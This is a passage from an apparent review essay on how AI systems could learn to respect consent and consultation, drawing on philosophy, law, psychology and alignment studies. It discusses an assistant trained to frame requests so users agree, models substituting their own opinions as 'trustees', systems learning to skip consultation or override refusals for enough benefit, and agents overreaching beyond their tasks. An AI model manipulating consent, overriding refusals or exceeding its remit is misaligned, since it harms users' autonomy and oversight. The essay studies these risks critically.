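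The robot would still have to make inferences, because if it needed explicit consent for everything, its owner would have to approve each movement of its arm. Demski thinks a robot that knows how its owner takes her coffee can add the cream without asking, but should require greater confidence when more is at stake. This differs from predicting consent because the robot is inferring what the owner's actual request for coffee covered, whereas the assistant that opens Chloe's archive is guessing at a request that nobody made to her.

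Consent also has to be informed, and nobody can foresee everything that follows from an action. A robot's trip to buy bananas will alter the weather in ways that eventually change which cities hurricanes hit. Demski thinks the robot's owner can agree to the trip without knowing this, but that the robot would need separate permission if it chose a route in order to cause hurricanes and an economic collapse. Stating that difference precisely is an unsolved problem. The proposal also keeps the main difficulty of value learning, because a robot can't know whether its owner is informed and agrees without working out what she believes and wants.

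One commenter objected that people already value autonomy, so a system that learned their values correctly would respect it as far as they wanted, and there would be no reason to impose it on them. Demski replied that the requirement is a safeguard in case the learning goes wrong. A system that is mistaken about someone's values can do a lot of damage by optimising for the wrong ones, but less if that person has to understand and approve each plan. Another commenter added that informed consent may be easier to learn than the whole of human values. That seems plausible for deleting files but less so for medical treatment, where doctors and courts still disagree about what a patient needs to know.

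### When the asker shapes the answer

In July 2024 Ramana Kumar raised a problem for any system that relies on actual consent. Someone with a lot of power over another person can influence every sign of what that person wants, even without meaning to. For example, an experienced babysitter knows what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each room. When she chooses the room, she largely chooses his request, and it is hard to say how she could leave the decision to him. Kumar sets aside cases in which the powerful party is selfish. The babysitter can face the problem even if she cares only about respecting the child's wishes.

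Suppose an assistant asks users whether it may move their photos to a new storage service. 80% agree if it mentions the extra space first, but only 40% agree if it mentions the monthly fee first, and all of that 40% would also have agreed to the other version. Both versions are accurate and complete. Another 40% of users would agree only if the space came first, so the assistant determines their answer when it picks the version. If it can also predict which users these are, it learns nothing by asking them. Training that rewards the assistant for obtaining consent would teach it to mention the space first.

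Requiring a system to ask therefore isn't enough without limits on how it may ask. Developers could fix the wording, or have someone other than the system choose it. Kumar emphasises that people need room, after they agree, to change their minds and to notice things they could not have anticipated. Kumar suspects that the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but doubts that anyone can remove the difference entirely.

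A commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that consent makes sense when each person is the best judge of their own good, which is nearly always true between adults. But he would want a superintelligent system that aimed to serve his interests to steer him away from dangers too complicated for him to understand. This argument treats protection as the only purpose of consent. Enoch's salt example, in which his daughter may well be right about his health, suggests that it isn't.

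### When nobody can ask

Doctors often have to treat a patient who can no longer decide for herself, when no option is clearly best and the choice depends on how she would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. A relative usually decides for her and is supposed to choose what she would have chosen. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), relatives often guess wrong and find the responsibility very stressful.

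Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about the treatments they would want in various situations, and software would use the results to predict a patient's choice from her demographic characteristics. Critics objected that this would not respect her autonomy even if the predictions were accurate. If the software predicts that she would accept a ventilator because 80% of people like her would, her own values play no part in the prediction.

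A larger group then proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient. Nobody has finished building it as proposed, but researchers including two of the proposal's critics have developed a similar prototype using somewhat different methods. Its mean accuracy reached 70.6%, which its developers say is at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

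Earp and colleagues, who include the people who made both proposals, sort the published criticism into four groups. Some critics doubt that the technology can work, for example because a language model's answers can change with the politeness of the question. Others worry about privacy, and about whether social media posts show what a person really values. Some think the predictor would have to be extremely accurate to be worth using when there are alternatives, and some fear that it would damage family relationships. Earp and colleagues accept that several of these concerns are serious but argue that they are reasons to design and regulate the system carefully, not to abandon it.

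Any prediction of this kind is hard to check. The patient can't confirm it, she may die if doctors follow it, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues recommend giving competent people hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers with what their relatives and the software predict. They point out that relatives' predictions are no easier to verify than the software's.

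Enoch's distinction gives people who insist on actual consent a reason to accept such a predictor. An unconscious patient can't exercise her sovereignty, so only the concern for nonalienation remains, and a good prediction can serve it. The distinction also shows that accuracy about choices may be the wrong target. A perfect predictor would predict that the man who fears needles would have refused the transfusion, but Enoch thinks the doctor may give it to him anyway. To reach Enoch's conclusion, the software would have to predict which of the man's wishes he stands behind, and comparing its predictions with stated choices doesn't test this.

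Prediction can also help patients give actual instructions. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion that the software could draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent, so that she can correct and approve it. The errors in 294 of 1,000 predictions would matter much less if patients could fix them.

This exception applies only when nobody can ask, and a system that is allowed to predict whenever it can't ask has an incentive to decide that people are out of reach. Chloe is travelling, but the assistant can wait until she lands unless the project will fail before then.

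### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as constituents would, or a trustee, who uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) applies the distinction to language models that vote on people's behalf.

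The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and had four models vote on a range of policies on each person's behalf. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much the person would benefit from each result in the short and long term, and the researchers combined these estimates using adjustable weights. Suppose a model scores a "yes" vote at 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a "no" vote at 60 and 50. "No" wins by 58 to 38 if the short term counts for 80%, but "yes" wins by 62 to 52 if it counts for 20%.

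The percentages below show support for four of the policies among the imaginary voters, first with the model as delegate and then as trustee.

| Policy | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Increase immigration | 59% → 77% | 66% → 98% |
| Provide universal healthcare | 63% → 96% | 65% → 100% |
| Require vaccination for public school | 83% → 89% | 97% → 100% |
| Raise tariffs on most imports | 63% → 99% | 60% → 56% |

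The trustees moved towards the experts on vaccination, where experts largely agree. On immigration and healthcare, where experts disagree, the trustees moved towards the position the model took when it was not voting for anyone in particular. Fulay and colleagues found this pattern across most of the policies, and more strongly for Republican and lower-income voters. Tariffs are an exception, because Claude Sonnet as trustee voted to raise them on behalf of nearly everyone, even though the researchers count the benefits of free trade among the points on which experts agree.

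The experiment shows how easily a model's own opinions can be mistaken for a judgement about someone's interests. It doesn't show that the delegates were accurate, since there were no real voters to compare them with. Burke could also take for granted that the electors of Bristol had chosen him, but nobody elected the model in either role. A human representative in either role holds office because people voted, and those people can vote again. A model doesn't gain that authority by predicting votes, even if its predictions are perfect.

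### Voice in setting an AI's values

Several groups have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a method called moral graph elicitation on 500 people representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what mattered in answering that question. When people replied with slogans, it asked what they had paid attention to when making their own choices. The interview was meant to produce a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, and 97% of participants produced one.

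Participants then read stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which ranks a value higher when highly ranked values point to it. On the abortion question, the value most common among women who had faced that decision rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

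Klingefjord and colleagues found that 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well. They also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. This is good evidence that people can accept a result in which their own view doesn't come first. But the question concerned the position of one value among its neighbours, and the researchers did not ask whether the right people had been consulted or what participants thought of a model trained on the graph.

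The method also has a version of Kumar's problem. GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore saw the case for every arrow before voting on it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and they suggest using real users' stories instead. They also say that the method does not resolve conflicts in which one side must lose.

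Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went as far as training a model. They built on Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and the model learns to prefer answers that follow them. On an online platform called Polis, 1,002 US adults proposed principles and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the proportions that agreed:

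score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

This protects the smaller group. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. A statement with 98% support in A and 65% in B has 87% support overall but scores only 0.64. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify, even though the first has more support overall.

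The formula doesn't protect people who are a minority within both groups. If 5% of each group objects to a statement on religious grounds and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the process still involves a kind of majority rule.

About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in the list Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it followed the public's principles. They made many of the decisions themselves. They removed statements that training could not implement, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity, and reworded and merged others.

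Companies have since consulted people outside the US. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with its written specification for how its models should behave. OpenAI says it changed the specification in response to some of the disagreements. In a follow-up, it had participants rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and add their own. Nobody else saw the criteria a participant added, so people could state their views but not persuade one another.

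These exercises give people a voice in how a system will generally behave, which is a doubtful substitute for a voice in its later decisions. Citizens do accept many laws that they had no individual say in, because they could vote for the legislature. But the residents of West Dulwich had elected their council too, and the court still required it to consider their document before it decided about their roads. The council couldn't learn what was in the document from an election, and an assistant can't learn what Chloe thinks about her archive from a survey of 1,000 people. The public can, however, decide in advance when a system has to ask. If participants had agreed that an AI should get permission before it opens private files, an assistant following that principle would have to contact Chloe.

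### Constant requests, withdrawal and bystanders

An agent that asked before every step would be of little use. If it took 200 steps a day and each request took 15 seconds to read and answer, its user would spend 50 minutes a day on requests. She would probably stop reading them, so her approval would no longer be informed. She could set permissions in advance for classes of action, but the wider the class, the less she knows about what she has allowed.

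Long tasks also make it hard to withdraw consent. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find a care home for her father. The agent sends his medical history to five homes, pays a deposit to one and hands the negotiations to a second agent. Then she changes her mind. The first agent can cancel the visits and perhaps recover the deposit, but it can't take back what the homes have read. It also has to reach the second agent, which may belong to another company and may keep negotiating until it does.

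Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts on such systems. They argue that human oversight works only if the person responsible has the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Someone who withdraws consent needs the same things. The woman may have none of them if she sees only the final result and another company holds the records of the steps that led to it. Better records would help, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that the records needed for accountability can become a form of surveillance. For example, a complete log of who received the father's medical history would itself contain information about his health.

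Some steps can't be undone, so the right to withdraw matters most before they happen. The agent could book visits without asking again but stop for approval before it sends out medical records. Stopping halfway can also do harm, for instance if the father has given up his flat and the new place falls through. The woman therefore needs to know, before she agrees, how far the agent can go before turning back becomes harmful.

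She can't consent on her father's behalf if he is competent, and he has never dealt with the agent. Many other people are in his position. Demski's robot has to watch its owner to learn what she wants. The owner accepted this when she read the warning on the box, but her visitors have not seen the warning. Demski suggests asking only the people whom an action affects, but admits it is unclear how this would work for actions with wide effects. If every effect counted, the agent would be unable to act, as it would be under a general consent rule, because a place for the father may mean a longer wait for another family.

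Enoch's idea of sovereignty can shorten the list. The father has final authority over who reads his medical history and whether he moves, so the agent needs his agreement to both. The other family has no such authority over the vacant room. They may be entitled to be heard by the care home before it decides who gets the room, but the agent doesn't need their permission to apply.

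## How concern for procedure is drawn out of human judgements

Before developers can teach a system when to consult people, they need to know how much people value being consulted. Ratings of past decisions, the obvious evidence, can mislead because consultation may also change the quality of the result. For example, consultation tends to improve a council's road schemes, so residents who rate the consulted schemes more highly may value having a say or may only value the better roads.

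### The identification problem

Statisticians call this an identification problem: several explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them. Suppose a scheme's score is

r = a × q + b × c

where q is the quality of the result in points, and c is 1 if the council consulted residents and 0 if it didn't. The learner has to find the weights a and b. Suppose also that every consulted scheme in the records is two points better than its unconsulted alternative, and that about 86% of judges prefer it. Under the standard formula for comparisons, that share corresponds to a gap of about 1.85 in score. The learner can conclude that 2a + b = 1.85, but many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The table gives three of them, with the share of judges that each predicts would prefer the consulted scheme in two new cases.

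| Weight on quality (a) | Weight on consultation (b) | Results equal | Unconsulted scheme two points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925 | 0 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 70% | 46% |
| 0 | 1.85 | 86% | 86% |

All three fit the records perfectly, but they differ on what to do when the better scheme is the one without consultation. That case may be rare in a council's records but common for an AI system that can plan good roads without talking to anyone. Real records contain some exceptions that a learner can use, but if there are only a few, its estimates will depend heavily on them.

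Matched pairs solve the problem by separating a from b. If judges compare two schemes with the same results, and the council consulted residents about only one, quality cancels out and the gap in score is b. Pairs in which the council consulted residents about both schemes but one worked better give a.

The judges also have to believe that the results are the same. Even if a description gives equal accident figures for both schemes, a judge might assume that residents who had their say will resent the barriers less. Resentment is a result too, so b would include some of the value of avoiding it. Researchers can state that residents were equally content afterwards, or ask judges what they assumed, but they can't list every consequence a judge might imagine.

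### The price of being asked

Suppose 70 of 100 judges prefer the consulted scheme when the results are equal. Consultation then adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to a scheme's reward. If each point of quality adds 0.5, consultation is worth 0.85/0.5, or about 1.7 points of quality. A scheme that skips consultation but is two points better scores higher, because it gains 1.0 for quality and loses 0.85 for skipping consultation. A system trained on this score will skip consultation whenever it expects to gain more than 1.7 points of quality by doing so.

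The figure is also imprecise. With 100 judges, the true share could plausibly be from 61% to 79%, which puts the value of consultation between about 0.9 and 2.6 points. The sample is too small to show whether a two-point improvement should outweigh consultation, even for people willing to trade one for the other.

Many people would accept trading procedure against outcomes for a road scheme, since hearings take time and money. They may not accept it when the choice is between an operation with the patient's permission and the same operation without it. A judge who thinks no medical benefit could justify operating without permission will choose the first, and so will a judge who would give up permission for a slightly better result. Because their answers are identical, a model fitted to them wrongly treats the first judge as willing to trade. The system then learns how large a benefit must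 be before it may ignore a refusal, though she thinks no benefit is large enough.

The value the learner infers for permission may not match any judge's. Suppose 40 judges would never trade permission for a better result, and the other 60 care only about results. When the results are equal, the 60 have no preference and split evenly, so 40 + 30 = 70 choose the operation with permission. The learner again infers that permission is worth 1.7 points, although no judge values it at that amount.

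Pairs with unequal results can reveal the mixture if the gap is large. If the operation without permission is two points better, the fitted score predicts that 46% will still prefer the one with permission, which is hard to distinguish from the true figure of 40%. If it is ten points better, the fitted score predicts less than 2%, but the true figure is still 40%. Developers who test only small differences could therefore miss a large group of people who refuse to trade permission for benefit. Even if they find this group, raising the weight on permission will not represent its view that permission has strict priority over benefit.

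### Voice before and after a decision

Psychologists who study hearings have faced the same problem, because people may like a hearing only for the influence they expect it to give them. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley separated this motive from valuing a hearing for its own sake in an experiment with 179 people. Before the participants did a task, the experimenter set a goal for it. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all.

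Participants who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke only afterwards, too late to change the goal, still rated it as fairer than did those who never spoke. The participants' sense of control explained only part of the effect of voice, so speaking seems to have had some value for them apart from any influence it gave them.

This is good evidence that people value voice for itself, but it also shows a danger in training on ratings of fairness. A system could learn to decide first and invite comments afterwards, which would earn it a better rating than inviting none, without it ever having to change a plan. The High Court required more than this of Lambeth Council. To teach a system the same requirement, raters need to see whether anyone considered the comments before deciding, as well as whether people could comment.

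The value of voice also depends on who is listening. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak varied with the characteristics of the authority that would hear their grievance. A weight learned from hearings before a human official may therefore be wrong for hearings before a machine. Some people might see little point in addressing a machine, and others might prefer it to an official they distrust.

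### What people pay to keep control

Economists prefer to see what people will give up for something, because people can rate it highly without giving up anything. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much money people sacrifice to keep the right to decide. Someone might keep control only because they expect to decide better than anyone else would, so the experiment had two parts to exclude that explanation.

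In the first part, a participant could choose a project and the effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to another participant. More effort raised the chance of success but cost more. Before delegating, she had to state the minimum effort she would require from the other person. At that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Her answer therefore identifies two lotteries that she treats as equally good, the one she faces if she decides and the one she faces if the other person does.

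In the second part, she valued the same two lotteries again, but nobody had a decision to make. If she had cared only about money, she would have given them the same value. On average, participants valued the lottery from delegation about 17% more. For example, someone whose own decisions led to a lottery worth $10 would hand over control only for one worth about $11.70. Most participants placed some value on control itself.

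The design is a careful version of a matched pair because it holds the money and the risks fixed and removes only the right to decide. But the 17% can't simply become the weight for consent in a reward model. It comes from small sums in a laboratory, and a right to choose a project is very different from a right to refuse surgery. The two cases also differ morally, because a participant who gives up control for a better lottery has agreed to the exchange, while a patient whom a system overrides has not, even if it makes her 17% better off. The system can use the price she puts on control to decide what to offer her, but she can still refuse the offer.

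### Lies that leave consent standing

Learning about consent from human judgements also requires knowing what people mean by it. In *Commonsense Consent*, the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers (2020) found that most Americans she surveyed think a person can consent even when she agreed only because of a lie. This contradicts the usual view in philosophy and much of the law that fraud invalidates consent because a deceived person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. The pattern held in more than two dozen scenarios, including surgery, police searches and contracts.

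Sommers tested whether respondents see more consent after lies than after threats because they disapprove less of lies. The test used a lie and a threat that a separate group had rated almost equally wrong, at 92 and 91 out of 100. In the lie, a man tells a woman who refuses to sleep with married men that he is single. In the threat, he says he will reveal her embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. Asked whether the woman had sex of her own free will, participants gave an average of 84 out of 100 for the lie and 30 for the threat. Their judgements of consent showed a similar gap, which hardly changed when Sommers adjusted for how wrong they thought the man's behaviour was.

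Some lies do defeat consent in the public's view. Most respondents thought there was no consent when a man got a woman to sleep with him by pretending to be his twin brother. The lie may defeat consent because her partner's identity matters so much to her, or because that identity is part of what she agreed to. Impersonation involves both, so this case can't show which explanation is right. Sommers therefore wrote scenarios that separate the two.

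In one scenario, a man is buying a $50 toy to give to charity. He doesn't much care which toy he buys, but he wants the reward points, which will help him earn a free trip to Europe. In one version, the salesperson lies about whether the purchase earns points. In the other, the salesperson tells him that he is buying a bicycle when he will receive a camera. Each of 604 participants read one version of this scenario or of a similar one about a medical examination or a tattoo. They rated how far they agreed that there was consent, and guessed how much what the lie was about mattered to the person deceived.

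Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, which reproduced the pattern with language models, gives the human averages on Sommers's seven-point scales:

| | How much it mattered to the victim | Was there consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the terms, such as the points | 6.31 | 4.72 |
| Lie about the thing itself, such as the toy | 5.46 | 3.68 |

Participants judged that there was more consent after the lie that mattered more to the victim. Relative to the scale's midpoint of 4, their average ratings leaned towards consent after a lie about the terms and towards no consent after a lie about the thing itself. Sommers concludes that people apply a common standard for what someone must know in order to consent, regardless of what that person cares about.

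It isn't obvious what counts as the thing itself, and lawyers have long criticised a similar distinction for having no principled boundary. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for a way to measure what counts that doesn't already rely on ideas about consent. The "by" test, a linguistic test of how people picture actions, predicted their judgements of consent, but a second linguistic test, the "basically doing" test, did not.

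### Copying the pattern or correcting it

Suppose an assistant proposes to move a user's photos to a paid storage service, and the user cares only about the price. If the assistant has learned the ordinary view of consent, it will treat a lie about the monthly fee as less serious than a lie about which photos it will move. Developers have to decide whether to count this as a success, because the system has learned what people think, or as a failure.

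There is a case for copying the pattern. Value learning is supposed to follow human judgements, and developers who correct the ones they dislike are replacing them with their own. Some legal theorists argue that criminal law should track ordinary people's sense of justice, partly because people are less willing to obey laws they find unreasonable. Users might find a system just as unreasonable if its idea of consent differed from theirs. The pattern also does not seem to come from misunderstanding the word "consent", since respondents also said that the deceived woman had chosen freely and given permission.

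Sommers rejects this argument where the law is concerned. She writes that community views can be wrong, and that this one imposes the same standard on everybody, whereas the purpose of consent is to let each person decide what matters to them. The public is also not unanimous. Depending on the scenario, between an eighth and a half of respondents did not think the deceived person had given valid consent. A learner that follows the majority would apply the majority's standard to these people too.

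Developers can correct the pattern without bringing in a morality that the public rejects. Sommers's respondents thought the liars had acted wrongly even when they thought the victims had consented. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that whether people regarded consent as valid depended on whether the person had the capacity to decide autonomously, not on whether she used it. Whether she used it did seem to affect how wrong they thought the act was. A developer who asks raters only "Did she consent?" will therefore miss an objection that they would have raised if asked "Was it wrong to treat her like this?"

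Asking both questions helps, but the first one still matters. If a system treats missing consent as an absolute bar and wrongness as a penalty, a large enough benefit can still outweigh the penalty for lying about the fee. It is probably better to correct the pattern in the system's own conduct, with a rule that permission doesn't count if the system got it by deliberately lying. An honest system loses nothing under this rule. The uncorrected pattern would still be useful for predicting how a jury or a customer will react.

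Complaints from users won't automatically correct it. One of Sommers's respondents described a doctor who had lied to him about whether insurance covered a procedure. The respondent was angry and thought he might have grounds to sue, but he still felt he had consented of his own free will. People who blame themselves in this way may never report the lie, and a developer who counts complaints would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

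### Dialogue that helps people state their values

Matched pairs work only if researchers know which feature to vary. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a conversation to find the features that matter to each person. They asked 21 people what they considered respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard. The orchard is a grid with four plots, each belonging to a different agent, and a blue agent earns reward by picking apples. Two trajectories with the same number of apples can differ in whose plot the apples came from.

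The system first groups the trajectories by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. She says whether the blue agent is being respectful, and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others that she might consider, and she explains why each does or doesn't matter to her. Next, the system asks about the trajectory it is least sure of, using the measure

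U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the model gives "respectful" a probability of 0.9 and "disrespectful" 0.1, U is 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, and her answer will be more informative. A language model then reads the whole conversation and acts as her personal reward model, judging new trajectories as she would.

Blair and colleagues compared this with a version that collected explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. Across this study and a second one, in which nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, the dialogue improved accuracy by 9–12%. That is encouraging, although all 30 participants came from one university and the blue agent had no way to ask the other agents for permission. The studies show that people can teach a model their own standard of conduct, but they don't test whether the method can capture concern for consent.

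The step in which the model suggests features may be the most useful one for procedural values. A participant who has talked only about apples might realise, when asked, that she also cares whose land the agent is on. But if the model suggests ownership and not permission, she may overlook permission. A suggestion could also lead her to say that she values something she had never thought about. Varying the suggested features across otherwise similar participants would show how much of the result comes from the suggestions.

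### Stated and demonstrated preferences

People can also write down what they want, or let a system infer it from their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent was given only the choices and another only the instructions, and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new problems.

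The agent that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent that read the instructions was right 71% of the time. Seeing two choices was enough to match the instructions. The instructions seem to have done worse because of how people write, since instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same problems worked about as well as the choices. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they did no better than chance at picking the one that worked better for them.

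Choices alone don't give developers enough information about consent. A lottery is fully described by its prizes and probabilities, so choices between lotteries contain no information about procedure. Everyday choices contain some, but it is usually hard to separate from preferences about results. If a woman hires the builder who consults her about every change, she may want to be consulted, or she may see consultation as a sign of a careful builder. A limited number of choices also can't establish that she would never allow something, which she could say in one sentence. Thirteen refusals to let an agent read her messages could mean that she would never allow it, or that nobody has yet offered her enough in return.

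The agent also has to follow what the user writes. Ellis and Huang gave some agents instructions and choices that pointed to different answers, and found that Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. A user who writes that she must always be asked, but has approved every request so far, could therefore get different treatment from different models.

### Permission rules that users write

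Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people can make such decisions in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through the same scripted, simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, were actions that went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

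One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. Members of the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model reviews | User's own rules |
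|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so they left most decisions for later. When the agent asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time.

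Anyone who chose "never" got no request to refuse, but this can't fully explain the rule-writing group's higher approval rate. Including the actions that their rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The comparison is also weaker because Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between this group and the one with the AI reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

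Yan's results look different if the question is consent rather than protection. A participant who approves $12 of travel insurance that she never requested has consented to it, so an agent that buys it respects her decision. The clearest preference in the rules is procedural, since people wanted the agent to ask in four cases out of five. An outcome signal that penalised every overreaching action would fail to capture that preference, because it would score actions the user approved the same as actions the agent took on its own.

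The approvals people give AI agents are weaker evidence of their preferences. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Time pressure and trust also affected how closely they examined requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so developers shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

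Refusals are ambiguous too. Suppose a user stops an agent from deleting a folder called "drafts". She may want to keep that folder, or she may object to the agent deleting anything to solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A second button would be a simple way to do this, and the learner would not have to infer which one the user meant.

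### A survey on how to choose an AI's values

All these methods ask people about particular decisions. An online survey of 1,000 people in the US, designed before ChatGPT came out, asked about the procedure for choosing an AI system's values in the first place. It described three very capable systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. For each one, respondents considered five ways to settle its instructions:

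- The company that made it decides.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
- The values of the people using it decide.
- The AI does what its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
- The AI considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes is best for society.

Respondents said either how developers should design the system or how much they would trust it. Leaving the decision to the company did very badly, especially on trust. Following the users' values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser, whose decisions would affect many people who don't use it. Having the AI work out what would be best for society did best across the three systems.

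These answers are weak evidence that people care more about results than about voice, because the options differ in more than whether people are consulted. The last option mentions the best outcome for society, while the option of a system that asks a wide range of people includes no promise of good results. A respondent who wanted both could reasonably choose the option that mentioned a good result, perhaps assuming that a very wise AI would consult people anyway. To find out whether respondents value consultation itself, researchers would have to describe two systems that reach the same decisions, one after consulting the public and the other without doing so.

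## Whether trained models respond to procedure or to its outward signs

Researchers can also use matched pairs to test trained models. If a model's answer changes between the two cases, it may be responding to the procedure or only to a word that usually goes with it, such as "approved" or "permanently".

### Consent obtained by a lie

The most encouraging evidence comes from Sommers's story of a customer who buys a toy for charity because he wants the reward points. Arbel gave the story to eight language models, which answered as 202 invented people with varied jobs, incomes, faiths and politics. Each invented person judged either the lie about the points or the lie about the product. Every judgement came from a session with no memory of earlier ones, so a model could not adjust its answer to one version to match its answer to the other. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales,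 with differences calculated before rounding.

| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there consent? People | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
| Was there consent? Models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |
| How much did it matter? People | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| How much did it matter? Models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |

Like people's answers, the models' answers indicated more consent after the lie that mattered more to the customer. This held for seven of the eight models individually, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a small difference the other way. Legal doctrine predicts the opposite pattern, so Arbel concludes that the models learned from the way ordinary people talk about consent, not from legal textbooks. Another possible explanation is that the models' training data included Sommers's 2020 article, which contains both the story and the result.

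The difference in consent ratings was also only a third as large as in people, and the models rated consent far below the midpoint of 4 after both lies. An assistant that counted any rating above 4 as consent would accept the customer's agreement after the lie about the points if it used the human averages, but reject it if it used the models' averages. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent. That reluctance does little harm when a model is judging its own conduct, but it would mislead a lawyer using the model to predict a jury's verdict.

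Arbel's models also distinguished consent from fairness. In another story, a consumer pays a $2.99 fee that appears only in the fine print, after a flyer and a salesperson have both promised no fee. All eight models rated the chance that a court would enforce the fee highest, the consumer's consent lower and fairness lowest. Ordinary people had ranked the three in the same order.

### Small changes of wording

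Arbel's test used a published story almost unchanged, and models can do much worse on edited versions of familiar stories. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies so that the meaning changed a lot. One edit turned a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" into a man who does it "to shave him". Four language models and 374 people rated the scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), with each person seeing either the original or the edited versions.

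The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's moved only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, the edits moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved the most.

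This kind of failure would be serious for consent, because "with her permission" and "without her permission" differ by only three letters. But none of the 30 edits changed only whether someone had given permission, and some of the new versions were absurd, such as one about an elderly mosquito at a lift door. The models, which also included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old.

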